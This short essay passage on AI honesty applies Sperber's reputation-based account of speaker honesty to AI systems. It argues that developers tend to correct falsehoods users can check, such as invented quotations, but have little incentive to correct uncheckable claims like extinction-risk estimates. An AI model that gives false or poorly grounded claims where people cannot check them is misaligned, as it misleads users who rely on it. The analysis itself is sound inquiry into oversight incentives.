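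Sperber's explanation of why speakers are honest is harder to extend to AI systems, because it depends on speakers' fear of being caught. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that AI systems don't have reputational concerns the way humans do. Their developers do, and can retrain a model that embarrasses them. Developers therefore have a reason to correct falsehoods that users notice, such as an invented quotation, but much less reason to correct a mistaken estimate of the chance of extinction, which no user can check.
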